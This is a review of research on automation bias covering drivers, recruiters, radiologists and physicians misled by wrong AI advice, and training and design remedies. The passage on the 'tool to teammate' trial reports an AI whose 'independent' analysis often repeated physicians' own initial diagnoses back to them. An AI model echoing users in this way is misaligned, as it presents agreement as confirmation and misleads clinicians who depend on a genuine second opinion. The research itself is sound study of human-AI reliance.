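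Experiments on accountability, in which people expect to have to justify their actions, give more support to teaching responsibility. Kupfer and colleagues report that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias in simulated flights when they made participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants checked the aid more and made better decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had earlier tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people.

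In their 1998 study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other information more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Imposing accountability may also have had little effect because pilots already feel so accountable.

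Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for their null result. People in experiments expect someone to evaluate them, so even the basic group may have felt responsible. Earlier research also suggests that accountability improves performance when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer only for the outcome. The study's message mixed the two, since it made people responsible for the decision and also told them they would be asked about their reasoning.

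That distinction may help explain why DeGuzman's video changed behaviour and the legal notice did not. The video showed drivers that they should keep looking at the road and what would happen if they didn't. The notice stated a legal obligation but not how much checking would satisfy it. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments differed in many other ways, but it would be easy to test by showing recruiters an error being caught and an error being missed.

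### What each approach does best

Teaching drivers about a system's limits is most useful when the limit is specific and they are likely to encounter it. In a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and co-workers, which DeGuzman cites, drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they came to one. Playing down the limits can also do harm. Körber and co-workers found that drivers whose training made takeovers seem unlikely and less critical trusted the system more and took longer to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the lane. Drivers with more trust also looked at the road less.

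Drivers also need to know something about the system's limits to interpret what they see. The drivers in the Volvo experiments who hit an obstacle while looking at it were already watching the road, as a lesson on duty would have taught them to do. Remembering that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle might have helped them more, but this is uncertain because they had also been told about the system's limits.

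The case for responsibility-focused training is that no list of limits is complete, and drivers forget the limits they never encounter. Of the 25 people in DeGuzman's online study who used the systems in the weeks before the follow-up, only three encountered a limitation. The single instruction "keep watching" applies on every journey, even when the system fails in a way nobody predicted. Drivers do not have to identify the type of failure before reacting, and the instruction gives them no reason to relax when the weather is good.

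A lesson can teach both the system's limits and the user's duty. Zheng and co-workers added information about the driver's role to training that already covered the limits of adaptive cruise control, and drivers with the fuller training used the system more. This suggests that a reminder of duty need not discourage people from using the system, though more use is not necessarily better use. DeGuzman's responsibility-focused video also combined the two to some extent, since it taught two limits by showing a driver coping with them.

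### Duty without the means to fulfil it

Teaching drivers their duty could become a way to shift blame onto them. A car maker chooses the sensors, tests the system and knows far more than any driver about where it fails. If it replaces information about those failures with a reminder that the driver is responsible, the driver takes on more of the blame and gains no new way of detecting a failure. DeGuzman's own argument gives some grounds for this worry, since she suggests that manufacturers may be more willing to distribute training that covers less about their technology's limitations and more about the driver's responsibility. She also cites Casner and Hutchins, who studied what driver training could learn from aviation and advised reminding drivers that they will probably be held responsible for whatever happens.

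But the benefit DeGuzman measured was in attention. Drivers in the responsibility-focused group made fewer long glances away from the road and took over sooner, so the training did more than tell them who was to blame. A driver who is reading a tablet can't notice an obstacle the system has missed, whatever the driver knows about radar. By improving attention, the training did supply part of the means to detect failures.

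The responsibility-focused video was only part of the drivers' preparation, however. The drivers had a monitor that alerted them when they looked away, and they had already seen the system fail once. In the online study, where people had to judge which situations required a takeover, the video was no better than the other one. A manufacturer that offered the lesson without the monitor, or without explaining the system's main limits, could not rely on DeGuzman's results to show that its drivers were prepared.

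The objection is stronger where a reminder of duty has no measurable effect on behaviour. Kupfer and colleagues' legal notice made people more likely to say that a sense of responsibility had led them to check, but their recorded clicks showed no significant increase in checking. An employer who relied on such a notice would have a document stating that the recruiter was responsible, but no evidence that the notice made the recruiter more likely to catch an error. Whether a recruiter or driver deserves more blame after receiving such a message is a separate moral question, but the message alone does not show that they were able to follow it.

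## Diagnostic advice: what trained clinicians still miss

Wrong advice from an automated aid changes many diagnoses by doctors, who ought to be better than most users at catching the aid's mistakes. They have spent years learning the task, they can usually recheck the scan or the notes, and some have taken courses on AI.

### How far wrong advice moves radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly assigned by an AI system. That category was correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez (2026) reports the share of correct grades by the radiologists' level of experience in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects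 doctors' reasoning.

| Radiologists' experience | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm that wrong advice did. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI. Correct advice may have raised the first column of figures, and radiologists would have made some of the errors in the second column anyway.

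Errors of that second kind can be common. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who didn't see the suggestion made that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Experiments that compare aided doctors with unaided ones tend to find smaller losses than the table suggests. Healthcare Dive reports one in which a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

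A 2026 eye-tracking study by Yan Chen and co-workers at the University of Nottingham did include unaided readings, and it still found a large effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the design. Ten readers assessed mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. (Sensitivity here is the share of cancers a reader finds, not d'.)

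These were omission errors. The cameras also showed that readers looked slightly less at these cases when they had the AI. Their gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI, and stayed there for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Differences of about 5% seem too small to explain why readers found little more than half as many of these cancers with the AI. Some readers may never have looked at the cancer, since one missed glance would barely change the averages, but others probably looked at it and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

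Readers also raised fewer false alarms with the AI. On 14 cases in which the AI had wrongly marked something, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. In one normal case, where the AI's three marks had scores of only 35, 35 and 10, the number of readers who wrongly recalled the patient fell from six to two, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. Because everyone read without the AI first, the experiment cannot fully separate the tool's effect from that of a second session.

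Test sets like these contain far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and they do not show that the tools do harm overall. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with no increase in cancers found between screenings.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

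The radiologists in these studies had not necessarily learned anything about AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual sources. For 22 physicians, the researchers left the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

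The scoring rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. Under the plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their first choice and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
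|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw 11.6-point gap in the reasoning score corresponds to a loss of about 23 points on the flawed cases. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice.

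The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse or just as well. The trial measures the bias that remains after training, so it is not evidence that training fails. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may be due to good advice helping physicians, as in the mammography experiment.

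Because the researchers planted the errors, the result is better evidence of how physicians read advice than of how often ChatGPT-4o is wrong. That makes it less likely to go out of date as models improve. But a model's own mistakes may cluster in unusual cases where the physician is also unsure, which would make them harder to catch than planted ones. Half the cases contained errors, so physicians who noticed one had good reason to doubt the rest of the advice. They would rarely have that clue with a more accurate system.

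In two related trials, all participants had already had AI training, so neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had 60 participants, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of accuracy cues, had 72.

### Experiments that vary the training itself

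To measure the effect of training, researchers have to randomly assign clinicians to receive it or go without. Few such trials exist, and the closest examples test something much shorter than a course.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues randomly divided 92 radiologists into seven groups. Before reading 15 mammograms with a simulated AI, one group watched a video in which experts described the pitfalls and limitations of medical AI. Another saw a video about its strengths, a third saw both sides and a fourth saw no video. The study used the other three groups to test different kinds of explanation. The radiologists graded each breast separately, and the AI was wrong on eight of the 30 grades.

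None of the videos significantly affected the radiologists' errors. Across all seven groups, they graded correctly 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. The published rates imply that they departed from about 35% of the wrong suggestions and 22% of the right ones, a d' of only about 0.4. The groups averaged 13 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. A large benefit was unlikely anyway, because the video on pitfalls gave only a general warning.

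Even shorter warnings have done no better. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a trial in which 186 fourth-year medical students each judged three cases with two possible diagnoses. They then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen, with or without a prominent reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that the reminder did not meaningfully change their diagnoses. The students gave the advice less weight than people in such experiments usually do, so they may already have been too sceptical for a reminder to add much. The researchers had also deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so the trial tested whether students would follow ChatGPT, not whether they could tell when it was wrong.

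Asking physicians to think about their trust has not helped either, at least without feedback. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians read patients' histories and an AI system's list of possible diagnoses. Some also did a trust-calibration exercise, which gave them no feedback that they were trusting the AI too much. They were no more accurate than the others, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%.

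Teachers have begun to build this kind of training into medical degrees. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a short exercise with 185 second-year students who had not yet started work on the wards. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, consulted an AI chatbot and then ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

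Everyone attended the lecture, so the study can't show whether the lecture protected anyone. Students with the lowest initial scores gained most. The chatbot may have helped the weakest students most, but low scores also tend to rise by chance on a second attempt. Hayden and colleagues found that students whose answers got worse and students whose answers improved both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for that, because a student who changes an answer after reading advice is right to call the advice influential. The 26 answers that got worse are stronger evidence, although a few students might have changed to a worse answer without the AI.

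In a randomised trial with 111 novice students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading AI explanations made students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so telling them to check whenever they felt unsure would not have been enough.

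### Clinical expertise as protection

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists graded correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, the groups scored almost the same. The experienced radiologists therefore resisted more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, the pattern that better discrimination (a higher d') produces. None of the experiments that gave clinicians warnings or videos achieved this.

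Some smaller studies had similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 trainee radiologists on written breast-imaging cases and found that those with more training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation lowered accuracy by about 21% among people using the AI, but not among physicians. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

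Other studies did not find that expertise protected users. In *AISIM*, a tool whose top three suggestions were all wrong almost quadrupled the odds that a user's answer would match one of them. These odds did not differ significantly between general practitioners, trainee radiologists and specialists, but the estimates were so imprecise that specialists' odds could have been anything from about a fifth to twice those of general practitioners. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who had more participants than Dratsch and colleagues, also found no significant difference by experience of reading mammograms. Expertise probably helps, but no one should rely on a particular specialist to resist wrong advice.

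No study seems to have compared clinical expertise directly with training about the aid, but there is good reason to expect expertise to matter more, because an expert can judge the image independently and compare that judgement with the AI's answer. A course on AI can teach doctors to look again, but that helps only if they can recognise what is there. Recognising an early breast cancer takes expertise that checking the cells in Vicente and Matute's images does not.

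Doctors may also lose expertise if they stop practising without the aid. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of unaided examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was a simple before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI use may explain the drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, a hospital that trains its staff on AI's failures while they lose practice at unaided examination could end up with less protection than it started with.

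Clinicians who resist bad advice can also gain less from AI help. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which seems to cover the same research as the Columbia article, reports that clinicians resisted wrong explanations well, but that explanations from a language model improved their accuracy less than any other kind. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Training such radiologists to be more suspicious of AI could make their performance worse.

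### What a curriculum on an aid's failures would contain

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, and his co-workers have proposed one training outline for breast imaging, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Radiologists would first read the scan without the AI and write down their impression. They would also learn how the AI commonly fails and study cases in which they and the AI had disagreed.

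Reading the scan first gives the doctor an opinion to compare with the AI's. Pesapane's team tested this step, with discouraging results. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI. In 30% of cases, the researchers had shifted the AI's recommendation by one category. Radiologists who saw the wrong recommendation before making their own decision followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it after a first reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (34%).

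The first of these figures can include mistakes that radiologists would have made without the AI, whereas the second counts only correct answers that they abandoned. Reading the image before seeing the AI's answer may therefore help less than the similar rates suggest. Many of those 61 cases look like what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, since the radiologist had already weighed the image and reached the right answer. The order may matter little for overall performance, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion.

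The first reading is still worth writing down. Without a record of it, a doctor who follows wrong advice simply appears to agree with the AI, and nobody can learn from the case. Some doctors may be reluctant to keep a record that could be used against them in a malpractice claim.

The lessons on failure types would need to be specific. The American College of Radiology (ACR) gives the example of an AI that marks scarring on a chest X-ray as pneumonia. A radiologist who checks the patient's surgical history and earlier scans would recognise an old scar. A lesson based on this example could teach trainees to open the earlier scans whenever the AI reports pneumonia in a patient who has had chest surgery.

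In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists examine 115 slides of throat tissue with and without an AI, at least two weeks apart. With the AI, the pathologists missed an invasive cancer in 35 of 312 readings. The AI had also missed the cancer in 19 of these, all from the same six slides. Some of those slides showed tissue cut at a slant or crushed during preparation, and one showed cancer growing beneath a normal surface. A teacher could show trainees dozens of examples of each.

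The AI had also given its answer a low confidence score on all six slides. The less experienced pathologists followed it anyway, although everyone had received a video tutorial and a written guide to the platform. Two specialists in head and neck pathology also got slides wrong, but their diagnoses were closer to the truth. A tutorial on where to find the confidence score is evidently not enough. Trainees may need to practise responding to a low score, for example by asking for a second opinion.

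A list of the AI's failures would still give these pathologists a distorted picture. In five readings, they used the AI and missed a cancer they had found without it. In 15 others, the AI correctly identified a cancer, usually with high confidence, and the pathologist downgraded it to a precancerous change. Overall, the AI reduced the number of missed cancers by about 19. A course that focused only on the five readings where the AI's help led to a missed cancer could easily make pathologists more likely to overrule the AI when it is right.

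Reviewing disagreements can teach both kinds of error if the teacher includes cases in which the AI was right, which may well be the majority. The pathologists disagreed with the AI in 32% of cases and corrected it in only about 30% of those. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment were also right in 30% of their disagreements. Each case needs a reliable answer, such as a biopsy result or several years of follow-up. Without one, the review shows only that two opinions differed. The teacher should also add cancers that both the doctor and the AI missed and that were diagnosed only later, since a search for disagreements will never find them.

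Clinicians need different training for language models, because the models' mistakes are written as fluent arguments. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. A citation also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. They seem to have believed the advice partly because a citation was present. Colson and Ballard (2026), in *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education*, propose teaching students to verify model output claim by claim, which would mean opening each source to see whether it supports the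 point.

Trainees could also practise with an aid that fails. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends running simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and pausing whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. The Berlin experiments are the best evidence for this kind of training, but their participants were engineering students. For an exam, teachers could adapt a task from *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025), in which final-year students judged ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong.

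Of these parts, researchers have tested only the unaided first reading on clinicians in any detail, and they tested it as a way of working, not as a lesson. The evidence for teaching failure types comes from studies of other tasks, such as Mozannar and colleagues' lessons on spotting traffic lights, and reviewing disagreements is so far supported only by argument. A hospital could test the whole course by training half of its radiologists first and giving both halves the same mixture of right and wrong advice some months later. It would have to recheck the list of failure types whenever the manufacturer updated the software, because an update can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

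## Design changes that do part of training's work

Even a good course reaches users one at a time, and they may have forgotten it by the time the aid fails. Safety engineers therefore try first to remove a hazard, then to guard against it, and only as a last resort to warn and train the people it could hurt. If a factory press could crush a worker's hand, engineers might have a machine feed in the metal so that no hand goes near the press. If that is impractical, they might fit a gate that stops the press whenever someone opens it.

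The gate protects even a worker who is new, tired or distracted, whereas training works only if the worker remembers it, sees that it applies and acts in time, on every occasion. Most of the drivers who had learned that lane-keeping assistance needs visible lane markings still left it on when a vehicle hid a marking.

For a decision aid, removing the hazard means preventing the wrong output or making sure that nobody depends on it. A diagnostic tool could withhold its answer when a tissue slide is badly prepared. A car maker could guard against misuse by letting partial automation run only on roads it can handle. But designers cannot foresee every failure, and the aid's wrong outputs come from the same process as its useful ones. Users still need training to deal with the remaining failures, and often to understand the safeguards themselves. A confidence score is one such safeguard, and the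 pathologists followed the AI even though the score they saw was low.

Many design measures for decision aids are really warnings, but they appear at the moment of decision, so the user has less to remember.

### Reliability cues for each case

A reliability cue shows the user how far to trust a particular output. The fullest test in medicine is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues published in June 2026. All 72 physicians in the trial had training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

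One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, followed by a numerical rating of the recommendation and a traffic light. The rating was the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the check was not fully independent of ChatGPT. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

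Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. That would be a large benefit, but the interval is also compatible with a small one.

The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every recommendation. All the physicians had already received AI training, so the result shows that cues can add to training, but not that they can replace it or work better than training.

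The planted errors may have made the cues look more effective than they are. Other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves. Language models learn from similar material, and when all three make the same mistake, the light may turn green on a wrong diagnosis.

A cue can do harm by flagging right outputs or by missing wrong ones. Suppose an aid errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, and its light turns red on 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and on 95 of the 950 right ones. Only about 30% of the red outputs are then wrong. A user who overrode all of them would correct 40 errors, introduce 95 and miss ten, leaving 105 errors, about twice as many as if nobody had supervised the aid. A red light should therefore prompt the user to check the output rather than reject it.

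The other danger is the ten wrong outputs that get no red light. About 99% of the 865 outputs without a red light are right, so the user has even less reason than before to examine them. The user can now make an omission error by missing a failure of the cue as well as a failure of the aid. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* raises a similar concern, that a wrong answer shown with high confidence may sway a clinician, but did not test this on clinicians. The strict rule for a green light in the 2026 trial should reduce this risk, but it should also lead to more orange and red lights on sound advice.

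### Deciding before the advice appears

A designer can also hide the advice until the user has given an answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a screen that does this for X-rays of joints. The reader marks features such as bony growths, chooses a diagnosis and rates their confidence. The AI's answer appears only after that, with its confidence and a heat map of the areas that influenced it, and the reader confirms or changes the diagnosis. The software records each step, including the first reading.

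Many public bodies show staff the system's output before they make their own judgement. In Catalonia, prison officials see a risk rating from a system called RisCanvi and then confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, imitated this procedure with 150 people who judged whether fictional defendants were guilty. Each person read the evidence in three cases. A supposed AI gave the right verdict in the first two and the wrong one in the third. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, and half judged it afterwards.

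In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the wrong advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it. Once the first group saw the advice and could revise their answers, only 43.2% were right. In the other group, 34.2% had been right when they confirmed or modified the same advice, and the difference between 43.2% and 34.2% was not significant.

Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright, but it made many of them unsure. The published counts imply that 32 of the 74 people who judged first chose the middle option, a medium probability of guilt, after seeing the wrong verdict. Judging first also had a drawback in the two cases where the AI was right. Only 35.1% of that group had judged both correctly on their own, compared with 63.2% of people who had seen the correct advice.

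Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a wider range of such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested and explained a replacement, but was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before accepting an answer. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

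| | Correct when AI wrong | Followed AI when it was wrong | Correct on all meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | 42% |
| Explained advice | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Explained advice with a forcing function | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, accuracy when the AI was right appears to have fallen from about 72% to 67%. People had become more willing to reject advice, whether good or bad, and perhaps slightly better at telling the two apart (d', a measure of this ability, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5). If the AI had erred less often than one time in four, the harm from rejecting good advice could easily have outweighed the benefit of catching errors.

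Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than advice that came with only an explanation. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital or employer that chose a design based on users' preferences might choose badly.

Having clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer gives limited protection against its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points when the feedback was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the feedback was right. Radiologists in Pesapane's study also abandoned many correct first readings when the AI contradicted them.

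Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, measured how making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice affects performance when that advice is mostly good. They gave 70 American physicians an AI system that offered its analysis either before or after the physician's own. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they did their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

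Deciding first added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. At that rate, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend about half an hour longer on them.

The trial also revealed an unexpected weakness in having physicians answer first, because they gave the AI their answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI may have been repeating the physician's diagnoses, which the physician would then mistake for confirmation. Designers could avoid this by making the AI complete its analysis before it receives the physician's.

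### Explanations and prompts to reflect

Explanations often fail to show users when the reasoning behind a recommendation is wrong, though that is their purpose. In the experiment with a systematically biased model, Jabbour and co-workers (2023) also tested whether visual explanations would protect clinicians, and *AI Consilium* reports that they did not eliminate the harm. It also describes a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

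Later reviews reach a similar conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. This suggests that an explanation is most useful when it makes checking easier. A heat map, for example, shows which parts of an image influenced the software's output, but a doctor still has to work out whether those parts support the diagnosis.

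Step-by-step reasoning from an AI gives the doctor more to check, and it improved diagnostic accuracy in one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than the diagnosis. A list of five possible diagnoses with reasons did not significantly improve accuracy.

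However, the accuracy of GPT-4's advice differed between the groups. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain answer, while the first diagnosis on its lists was right in 65%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-4's better diagnoses rather than from radiologists catching more errors.

Software can question users about a recommendation or show them evidence against it, instead of justifying it. Jovchevski and colleagues proposed both in 2026 as remedies for strong automation bias, drawing on earlier work by others. A "reflection machine" prompts the user to consider why the aid gave its advice, what else might explain the case and what the aid might have missed. A "defeater" shows a reason to doubt the advice. If a tool diagnoses one condition from a scan, the defeater might display blood results that point to another.

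These are conceptual proposals, and Jovchevski and colleagues report no trial showing that either one helps users catch more of an aid's errors. They concede that some users do not have time to reflect, that too many defeaters could overload people, and that compulsory questions could become a formality. To keep the questions from becoming a formality, they suggest varying them and adapting them to what the user writes. That may help, but it also makes each question take longer.

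Software that could detect evidence against its own recommendation could often have used that evidence to make a better one, so a defeater is most likely to help if it draws on information the aid did not use, such as a surgical history showing that a mark on a chest X-ray is an old scar. The defeater would also have to stay off in most cases where the aid was right, or it would have the same problem as a light that is too often red.

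The nearest test of reflective questions comes from office work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI drew up a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both.

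Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse, though users thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful. The experiment supports the idea that a well-chosen question can help, but it tested people judging drafts rather than doctors deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.

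### Monitoring the driver's attention

An attention monitor checks whether a driver is supervising the car and gives an alert if not. Some cars detect grip or pressure on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. The alert doesn't depend on the driver remembering their training, so monitoring is well suited to lapses that build up over a long, uneventful journey. The monitor acts as a guard as well as a warning if the car also slows down or withdraws the automation when the driver ignores the alerts.

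A driver can avoid a steering-wheel sensor's alerts by holding the wheel while reading a phone. A camera is harder to fool, but it measures where the driver is looking, not what the driver understands. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments were looking straight at the obstacle when they hit it. Needless alerts from monitors can also annoy drivers, who may then stop using the automation or look for a way round the sensor.

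DeGuzman's simulator study suggests that training can add to the effect of a monitor. But every participant drove with a monitor, so the study cannot show how much effect the monitor itself had.

### Names and displays that state the driver's role

A system's name shapes what drivers expect before they read a manual or see an alert. Singer and Jenness (2020) studied this for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*. Their 90 participants drove the same vehicle after a short introduction to its partial automation. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received upbeat training that stressed what it could do. The other half learned about "DriveAssist", with more emphasis on its limitations, as Autonomous Vehicle International describes.

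Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users, AAA finds* reports that 65% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable eating while driving, against 27% of the DriveAssist group. The figures for using a handheld phone were 45% and 13%. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group.

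These differences are large, but the researchers changed the name and the training together, so the upbeat lesson could account for most or all of the effect. Separating the two would take four groups, with each name paired with each lesson. The figures also record what people said they would feel comfortable doing, which may differ from what they would do. Still, the study shows that the way a company presents a system can encourage the habits that safety training tries to prevent. Misleading names have also become an issue in court.

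A display can show the driver's role whenever the system is on. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, 37 people saw displays for several levels of driving automation. One version used meaningful names and short reminders of the driver's responsibilities, and the other did not. People who saw the informative version gave significantly more correct answers about their role and what they were allowed to do. It also helped them rank the systems by level of automation.

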